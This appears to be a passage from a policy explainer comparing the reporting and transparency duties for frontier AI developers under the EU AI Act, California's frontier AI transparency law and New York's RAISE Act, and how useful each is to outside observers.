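The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would give outsiders a record that doesn't depend on patents or share prices. But these duties mainly apply to models that companies offer on the European market, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

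California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ calculations, and places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks, report on new frontier models when they release them, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The last duty is the most useful for this purpose because it can cover a model that no customer has seen. However, the summaries go to officials, and the public may learn little from them.

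New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports can reveal that a dangerous capability exists, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer with no reports might have safer models, weaker models, or staff who missed a problem.
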